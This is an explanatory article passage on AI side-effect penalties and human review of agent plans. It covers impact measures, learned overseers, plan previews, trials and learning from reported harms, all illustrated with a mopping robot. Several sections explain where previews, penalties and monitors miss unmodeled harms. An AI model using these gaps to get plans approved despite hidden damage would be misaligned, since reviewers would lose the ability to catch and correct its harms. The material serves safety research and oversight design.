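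In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri add that both methods need a learning period before they offer protection. In Krakovna and colleagues' implementation, for instance, the agent knew only the routes between states that it had found by exploring. If a robot has to break vases to learn what breaking one rules out, it needs a safe place to practice. Schimpf and Fluri suggest including epistemic uncertainty in future penalties, as UNISafe does by treating futures as failures when its predictors disagree about them. They support their criticisms with arguments rather than experiments.

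### Learned encoders and language models

Computing reachability for every pair of states is practical only in tiny worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scales AUP up to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. Its single auxiliary reward is the output of an encoder that compresses each observation into one number. The encoder was trained through random exploration, so nobody had to choose the reward by hand. But the resulting penalty ignores any change that doesn't affect the encoder's present or future output. Likewise, if a robot computed its penalty from a learned latent state, any information its encoder dropped would be missing from both the penalty and the preview.

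*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a newer variant in which the agent imagines an action's consequences and is penalized for the average drop in several value functions, compared with doing nothing for one step. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of tool-using language-model agents when evaluating finished agents. One exception it mentions is POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

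*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on agents that can do each other favors, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Among favors designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Because the penalty applied to a harm the researchers had already identified, the result is useful evidence about how much caution reduces helping, but not about harms that nobody listed.

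Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP but no longer require value functions. Any programs that give an action a score can act as overseers, including small language models. With qᵢ for the score from overseer i and a₀ for a cautious fallback action, the penalty is

Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is its own rating. The system also sets λ automatically. After each action it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

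λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the loss rate that the builder will accept and η is the step size. Harm makes the system more cautious, and every harmless action makes it a little less so.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored them on one ethical dimension, such as honesty. Over ten runs of one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 percent without the penalty. With a target of 10 percent, the rate fell to 10.9 percent and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15 percent, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without the penalty.

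They also prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the proof assumes that Δ is above zero for every action except the fallback. To see why this assumption is needed, suppose the five-liter mopping plan rates 0.2 higher than a harmless fallback. If its Δ is 0.01, the system rejects it once λ reaches 20. But if the overseers give both plans the same scores, Δ is zero and raising λ never makes the system reject the mopping plan.

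Someone also has to observe the losses. If nobody looks under the floorboards, the system counts every ruined floor as a success, and λ falls. Overman and Bayati show that delayed feedback is acceptable if the delay is bounded, so a complaint weeks later could still raise λ. If the overseers score the five-liter plan even slightly differently from the fallback, enough complaints will lead the system to reject that plan, even though no overseer knows about seepage.

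### When a penalty can still help

A penalty can discourage an unmodeled harm if the harm also changes something the model represents. Naiff and Goel give the example of the Moon disappearing. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about, so it is a good proxy for a large impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose using many such proxies at once, describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. This is a reasonable approach to catastrophes, but damp floorboards are too small and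 local an effect to change quantities like these.

A proxy for seepage would have to be more closely tied to the floor's condition. Suppose the robot has a humidity sensor, and the air stays damp for days after water gets under the boards. A penalty on humidity protects the floor only if the world model predicts the dampness before the robot mops, which requires training on floors where it occurred and a rollout long enough to include it. Harmless plans must also raise the humidity less than harmful ones. Finally, the penalty must count temporary changes. Relative reachability with γ = 1 doesn't, because the air dries out again and every state the model represents remains reachable.

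A penalty can also help by favoring smaller plans, if those happen to do less unmodeled damage. Suppose the robot has a full six-liter tank, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each liter left for other jobs. Using half a liter loses 0.5 of the 6 possible points, and using five liters loses 5. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the scaled penalties are 0.06 and 0.56. The planner then chooses the half-liter plan unless the five-liter plan saves enough time to earn over 0.5 more reward.

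The penalty protects the floor because water in the tank is valuable. If the robot can refill the tank in a minute at a nearby tap, either plan leaves nearly six liters attainable, so the penalties are almost equal and the planner chooses the five-liter plan again.

This kind of protection works only if, among the plans the planner is choosing between, those with more unmodeled damage also have higher measured impact. In the earlier search over 100 plans, the ten with an unmodeled harm scored an average of one standard deviation higher than the others. A penalty that cancels this advantage without changing the spread of the scores lowers the chance of picking one of the ten from 53 to 10 percent.

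A penalty on modeled side effects can also favor plans with worse unmodeled ones. The half-liter plan goes over each part of the floor twice, so the robot may have to move the chairs twice. If the model represents chairs but not seepage, a penalty on moving chairs favors the five-liter plan. When such a penalty gives the harmful plans a further advantage of one standard deviation, the planner picks a harmful plan 93 percent of the time.

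A builder can find out whether plans with higher penalties leave more or less moisture under the boards by carrying out high- and low-penalty plans on test floors and measuring it. With those measurements, however, it may be better to train the model to predict the moisture directly.

### Other people's goals and questions to the user

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the robot itself can still do, which isn't always what people or animals need. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues presented an alternative for symbolic planners, which represent the world as a list of named facts, for example that a particular square of a map has oil on it.

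Their main example is the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. If the truck can go back and clean up the oil, every state remains reachable, so relative reachability with γ = 1 doesn't penalize the leak. But the beaver and the raccoon still can't get past the oil, because nothing makes the truck go back to clean it up.

The 2022 work gives the planner three possible objectives. The first is to minimize the number of goals that become unreachable for other agents, given a list of goals that each might have. The second assumes that the other agents follow particular policies and minimizes the number of goals that they would no longer reach by following them. The third is to change as few facts as possible, without trying to work out which changes are bad, so oil on a square that no animal needs is penalized as much as oil on the beaver's only path. Under the first objective, the truck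 has to clean only a few squares. The researchers translate each objective into an ordinary planning problem with costs, which existing planning software can solve.

The first two objectives need information about the other agents, which the researchers wrote by hand for their examples. If the model has no facts about oil, driving straight to the factory looks ideal under all three objectives.

Another approach is to ask the user which side effects are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed a planner for models that describe each situation by a set of features, such as whether a door is open. The planner is told that it is allowed to change some features, and it asks the user about others that a useful plan would change. Suppose a model has 40 features and the fastest plan across a room would open a door, move a rug and switch off a lamp. For that plan, the user would have to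 answer at most three questions rather than consider all 40 features.

This partly answers Wentworth's objection that reviewers don't know what to ask, since the planner generates questions from its own predictions. A user who never thought about the rug still gets a question about it. But the planner can't generate a question about whether the floorboards are allowed to get wet if it has no feature for moisture under the floor, and it won't generate one if it predicts that the boards will stay dry.

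### Foreseeable effects

*Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, says low impact is appealing because it may be a simpler idea than avoiding bad impacts, which requires knowing what people value. An AI told to paint all cars pink should do so without disturbing much else, even if nobody has listed what it should leave alone.

Measuring impact is difficult. Every action affects everything in its future at least slightly, since even the twitch of a thumb changes the pull of gravity on distant atoms. A penalty that counts the variables affected is therefore the same for every plan and doesn't influence the choice. Chaotic systems cause a similar problem, because an AI that has already changed next year's weather by moving some air may incur no further penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose.

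One possible fix is to count only foreseeable effects. A planned lightning strike would count, but not its unpredictable influence on later storms. Arbital objects that this confuses what the AI knows about effects with the effects themselves, and asks whether releasing a poison would then be acceptable as long as the AI doesn't know who will be hurt.

Armstrong and Levinstein see some dependence on what the AI can predict as an advantage. If an AI can't predict a quantity well, its estimates with the AI on and off will be close together, which helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. That makes sense if the danger is an AI with a plan to take over. With a mopping robot, however, the accidental effects are the danger, and a penalty on foreseeable effects leaves out any the robot can't predict. If two robots have the same planner but only one has a model that includes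 seepage, the robot whose model omits it will give the five-liter plan a lower penalty.

Adding a penalty can also push the planner toward unmodeled harms, much as removing plans with disclosed harms does. Arbital warns that the new best plan may closely resemble the old one but exploit a gap in the definition of impact.

Arbital also suggests that an impact measure too crude to choose plans could still be used to show the operators all of a plan's large impacts, sorted by size, so that they can decide which are acceptable. Ideally, the operators would then know about every large effect.

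A preview could include such a list. A list computed from the latent state rather than the video could include the puddle behind the refrigerator without anyone asking, provided the system can translate that part of the latent state into words. The list wouldn't mention seepage, but it could mention the five liters of water, which might give a knowledgeable reviewer a clue. The order also matters, because if the system ranks impacts by how much they limit the robot's later options, a tank that takes a minute to refill will be near the bottom.

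## Deciding whether to approve a plan with a clean preview

A preview is clean if it shows no harm. A clean preview is good evidence against harms that the world model represents but little or no evidence against harms it doesn't, so a reviewer needs some idea of how common each kind is.

### How much risk remains

Suppose a planner submits 10,000 plans for review. If the robot carried them all out, 200 would cause a harm that the model represents, 100 would cause an unmodeled harm, and none would cause both. The preview reveals 95 percent of the modeled harms and gives no false alarms.

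The reviewer rejects the 190 plans whose previews show a harm, which leaves 9,810. These include the 10 plans with modeled harms that their previews did not show and all 100 plans with unmodeled harms, so a plan with a clean preview has a 110/9,810, or 1.12 percent, risk of harm. About nine tenths of that risk comes from unmodeled harms.

A perfect preview would catch the last 10 modeled harms but lower the risk only to 1.02 percent. The reviewer could instead keep the original preview and have the robot try each plan on a small scale first. If these trials expose 60 percent of the remaining harms, the risk falls to 0.45 percent.

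| Review | Plans left | Harmful plans among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 | 3.00% |
| Original preview | 9,810 | 110 | 1.12% |
| Perfect preview | 9,800 | 100 | 1.02% |
| Original preview and trial | 9,744 | 44 | 0.45% |

Whether 0.45 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. If a successful plan is worth 1, a harmful one costs C and a rejected one is worth nothing, approval pays when the risk p satisfies

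1 − p > C p, or p < 1/(C + 1)

With C = 150, the risk must be below 0.66 percent to justify approval. Neither preview alone is enough to bring the risk that low, so the reviewer needs the trial before approving. The 9,810 trials lead to 9,700 successes and 44 harms, for a total gain of 9,700 − 150 × 44 = 3,100, or about 0.32 per trial. If the resources a trial uses are worth more than about a third of a success, the reviewer does better to reject the plan without a trial.

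The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows all these rates, that all harms are equally bad, and that a trial does no damage and exposes both kinds of harm equally well. The most important assumption is the 1 percent rate of unmodeled harms. If that rate were below 0.55 percent, a clean preview would be enough without a trial, and if it were above 1.5 percent, even a clean trial wouldn't justify approval. The quality of the preview matters much less. If it caught only 80 percent of modeled harms, the risk after the trial would still be 0.57 percent.

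The rate of unmodeled harms among the plans a planner submits is also hard to estimate. The earlier 100-plan example shows that a search can raise this rate far above the rate among all candidates. Previews don't help, so a builder has to carry out plans and inspect the results later. If 300 plans in a row cause no unmodeled harm, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.55 percent takes about 545 such plans, and in an old kitchen someone would have to check under the boards after each one.

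### A procedure for the reviewer

These rates are averages, and a reviewer can often learn more about a particular plan. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Read the actions as well as the outcome. Both mopping plans end with a clean, dry floor, but one uses ten times as much water. With a software agent, the reviewer should read the commands and check which accounts and files they can change.
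2. List what the model doesn't track. The builder can supply the sensors, the harms that the model predicted correctly in offline tests, and the length of the rollout. The reviewer then asks what else the actions could affect. For the five-liter plan, the list would include moisture under the boards and anything that happens after the rollout ends.
3. Look for evidence from outside the model, such as the floor manufacturer's instructions, records of earlier jobs, or the advice of someone who lays floors. Watching the preview again doesn't count, because it can't contain more about a harm than the model does.
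4. Try the plan where a mistake is small and reversible. The robot could mop one square meter in a corner, using as much water per square meter as in the full plan, and someone could measure the moisture under the boards the next day. Half a liter spread over the whole kitchen would be a different plan, and would reveal little about this one.
5. Compare the remaining risk with the stakes, then approve the plan, reject it or ask for another.

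Outside evidence can change the decision. Suppose earlier records show heavy use of water in 40 percent of the plans that did harm despite a clean preview, but in only 10 percent of the harmless ones. A plan with a clean preview then has a risk of 4.3 percent if it uses a lot of water and 0.75 percent if it doesn't. An average trial lowers these figures to 1.8 and 0.30 percent, so at C = 150 the reviewer should still reject the plan that uses a lot of water. The trial would have to expose more than 85 percent of the harms in such plans to justify approval. That may be realistic if someone has worked out from the first three steps that the trial should measure moisture.

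People don't always examine a plan this critically when it looks sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with language-model agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors. But it didn't make their trust match the results, possibly because plausible plans misled them into trusting an agent that was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse.

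He and colleagues conclude that the amount of human involvement should depend on the task and the user. The risk calculation is one way to decide. With the rates above, a clean preview is enough by itself if a harm is less than about 88 times as bad as a success is good, so the reviewer can keep the full procedure for plans with higher stakes.

### Choosing among different plans

Klassen and colleagues' suggestion to let users choose among several plans draws on a method from *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2012). When the user's preferences are unknown, the method produces a small set of plans, each at least a chosen distance from the others, aiming to include one the user will like.

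One way to measure the distance between plans p and q is to compare their sets of actions, A(p) and A(q):

distance = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

If two plans have three actions each and share two of them, there are four different actions in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Another measure compares the states the plans pass through. A third compares the plans' causal links, which record how one action makes a later one possible.

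Comparing plans by their actions works better for unmodeled harms than comparing their predicted states, which can differ only in what the model represents. The two mopping plans have the same predicted result, a clean, dry floor, so a planner comparing states might treat them as near-duplicates and show only one. A planner comparing actions would tell them apart, provided that it treats mopping with half a liter and mopping with five liters as different actions.

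Nguyen and colleagues tested all three measures on delivery problems. Their planner found plans one at a time and required each to differ enough from all the earlier ones. Its sets were on average 4.25 times as diverse as randomly generated sets when measured by actions, 7.31 times by states and 2.79 times by causal links. On the hardest problem, the planner took about three minutes per plan when comparing actions, while random generation took over an hour and a half.

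The requirement for different actions was the hardest to meet, but meeting it usually produced different states too. In sets made by requiring different actions, the distance between states averaged 1.26 times the distance between actions. When the planner was required to produce different states instead, the distance between actions averaged only 0.49 times the distance between states. A builder who wants a reviewer to see different ways of doing the job should therefore require different actions.

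The paper's other method could discard a less harmful plan before the reviewer sees it. It applies when the planner is given time and cost as the user's criteria, but not their relative weights. The planner then searches for plans that are best under at least one weighting. In one example, only three of seven plans qualify. The half-liter mopping plan takes longer than the five-liter plan, and if water costs almost nothing, it has no measurable advantage under these criteria. The planner would probably discard it, even though it spares the floor.

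Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that users can fully inspect a large set of plans, so they keep the sets small. Their experiments measured diversity and computing time, not how often a person with such a set would avoid a harm. *Polyscene* (2026), which uses planners to write scenarios, describes first generating many plans and then selecting a diverse subset. That approach would suit planners like the one in *LeWorldModel*, which already generate thousands of candidates.

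More recent studies support showing people concrete plans, although they concern preferences rather than harms. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan trips and shopping. A traveler who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily accept a lower rating at half the price but not realize this until they see the options. The agent could revise such a request before planning, either by asking a simulated user questions or by showing that user plans.

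In the travel tasks, showing plans worked better than asking about preferences when the user gave the same number of answers. It raised the F1 score by 9.7 points with one language model and 11.2 with another. The F1 score here measures how well the plans allowed by the revised request match the plans the user would accept. The researchers also compared the simulated user with 20 people, most of whom agreed with it in 11 of 12 scenarios and who split evenly in the last. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) similarly reports that travelers discover some of their constraints by looking at concrete examples.

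These results suggest that a reviewer will learn more from seeing two mopping plans than from being asked which side effects matter. But the travelers were reacting to prices and ratings shown in the plans. A reviewer who compares half a liter of water with five liters still has to know that water can get between old boards.

### Learning from harms after they happen

Some harms become known only after a system is in use. In their overview of side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road, which refused to move. Developers later programmed in the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward.

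*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes using feedback to teach a system about side effects that its model omits. In the paper's main example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model includes only what affects how long the job takes. People give the robot feedback on its actions, and it learns to predict which other actions are harmful, penalizes them, and plans again.

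The task still comes first, so the robot may give up only a limited amount of performance, called the slack, to reduce harm. To find the smallest slack that avoids the harm completely, the method compares the best plan overall with the best plan that uses no harmful actions. If the fastest way to mop takes 20 minutes and the fastest harmless way takes 26, the smallest slack is six minutes. If every way of doing the task causes harm, no amount of slack can avoid it, and the user has to choose a limit.

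The researchers tested several kinds of feedback in two simulations, one with the box and one with a car that splashes water when it drives fast through puddles. When the robot asked for approval of randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to greatly reduce harm. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and names a better action, were also efficient. Demonstrations of the whole task were less reliable, even in large numbers, because they don't cover situations the person never enters.

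Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein also found in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) that each kind of feedback has its own bias. If a person objects only to severe harms, a robot never learns to avoid mild ones. After a correction, the robot assumes every other action in that situation is unacceptable, although several may be fine.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in their overview that when someone else provides the feedback, the robot may need to observe only the conditions that trigger the harm, not the harm itself. The mopping robot could learn from complaints that five liters on old wood is bad, even though its model has no variable for moisture under the boards. The preview of the five-liter plan would still end with a clean, dry floor, but the planner would now rank the half-liter plan higher.

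This works only if the model represents the conditions that trigger the harm. In another test of the box task, the researchers removed the type of surface from the features used for learning, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. The robot then got conflicting feedback about situations that looked identical to it, and had trouble learning to avoid the harm. A mopping robot that couldn't tell wood from tile would have the same trouble learning from complaints about swollen boards.

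The method also needs a penalty for each action in each situation, so it can't handle harms that arise only from a whole sequence of actions. A reviewer's rejection of a complete plan is even less specific than a complaint, since it may not identify any cause. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) similarly concludes that human interventions alone don't fully specify a task. Combining them with what the robot had learned before worked better.

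If the robot can't learn to avoid a side effect, people can sometimes change its surroundings. In a second set of experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated a user who watches the robot and then picks a change, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. In the box task, the user had 24 possible changes to choose from and, after watching at most five runs, found one that prevented the harm without altering the robot's plan. In a driving task with potholes, ten runs were enough if the user considered every possible change. Learning from feedback failed in both tasks, partly because the robot's model lacked the relevant features.

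The owner of the old kitchen could similarly seal the joints or fit the robot with a half-liter tank. Neither change requires a better world model, but the owner has to know about the seepage first.

Reports from other people can provide that knowledge. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public repository of such incidents. Each entry gives the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. In the third step of the procedure, a reviewer could search it for similar actions. A builder could use it to decide which harms to test for.

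### What a trial can miss

A trial can't expose a harm that appears only after the trial ends. Suppose half of the unmodeled harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts, and the trial exposes 60 percent of the others. Then 74 harmful plans remain among 9,774, a risk of 0.76 percent, and approval is no longer justified at C = 150. Measuring an early sign of harm can help. For example, boards may take weeks to swell, but a meter can detect the moisture within a day.

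Delay also affects learning from reports. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their feedback method for harms that people notice immediately after an action and that aren't critical to safety. Slow damage can spread widely before anyone reports it. If 1,000 robots use the five-liter plan once a week and the boards take three weeks to swell, the robots will have mopped about 3,000 times before the first complaint. If the manufacturer starts with ten houses and waits a month before expanding, they will have mopped about 40 times.

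Some actions have no small, reversible version. An agent can't send part of an email to see how the recipient reacts, and deleting even one customer's records is permanent for that customer. A software agent can often work on a copy of the system first, but the copy won't show what happens in the outside world. If nobody can undo a step, the reviewer has to rely on evidence from outside the preview or ask for a plan without that step.

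A trial may also fail to reveal problems that full use would cause. When one square meter of a wood floor is wet, the surrounding dry wood can absorb some of the water, but when the whole floor is wet, the water can escape only into the air and the space below. A single mopping may do no damage even if weekly mopping for a year would. An agent that works well with ten test accounts may overload a server with ten thousand. The reviewer should ask what changes with size or repetition, and enlarge the trial in stages if the answer isn't clear.

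Klassen and colleagues suggest monitoring a running plan for side effects, as well as checking whether the goal is still reachable. Detecting an unmodeled harm this way requires an instrument or observer that doesn't depend on the world model.

Finally, there are harms that neither the model nor the reviewer can foresee. A trial can reveal one by accident, for instance if someone notices an odd smell near the test patch, but nobody can plan to measure something they haven't thought of. These harms still count toward the rate of unmodeled harms, and at moderate stakes a reviewer may reasonably accept them. At very high stakes, where a harm is 10,000 times as bad as a success is good, the trial would have to expose more than 99 percent of the harms left after a clean preview to justify approval. A small trial is unlikely to do that, so the reviewer should reject the plan or ask for one whose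 effects are easier to contain and undo.
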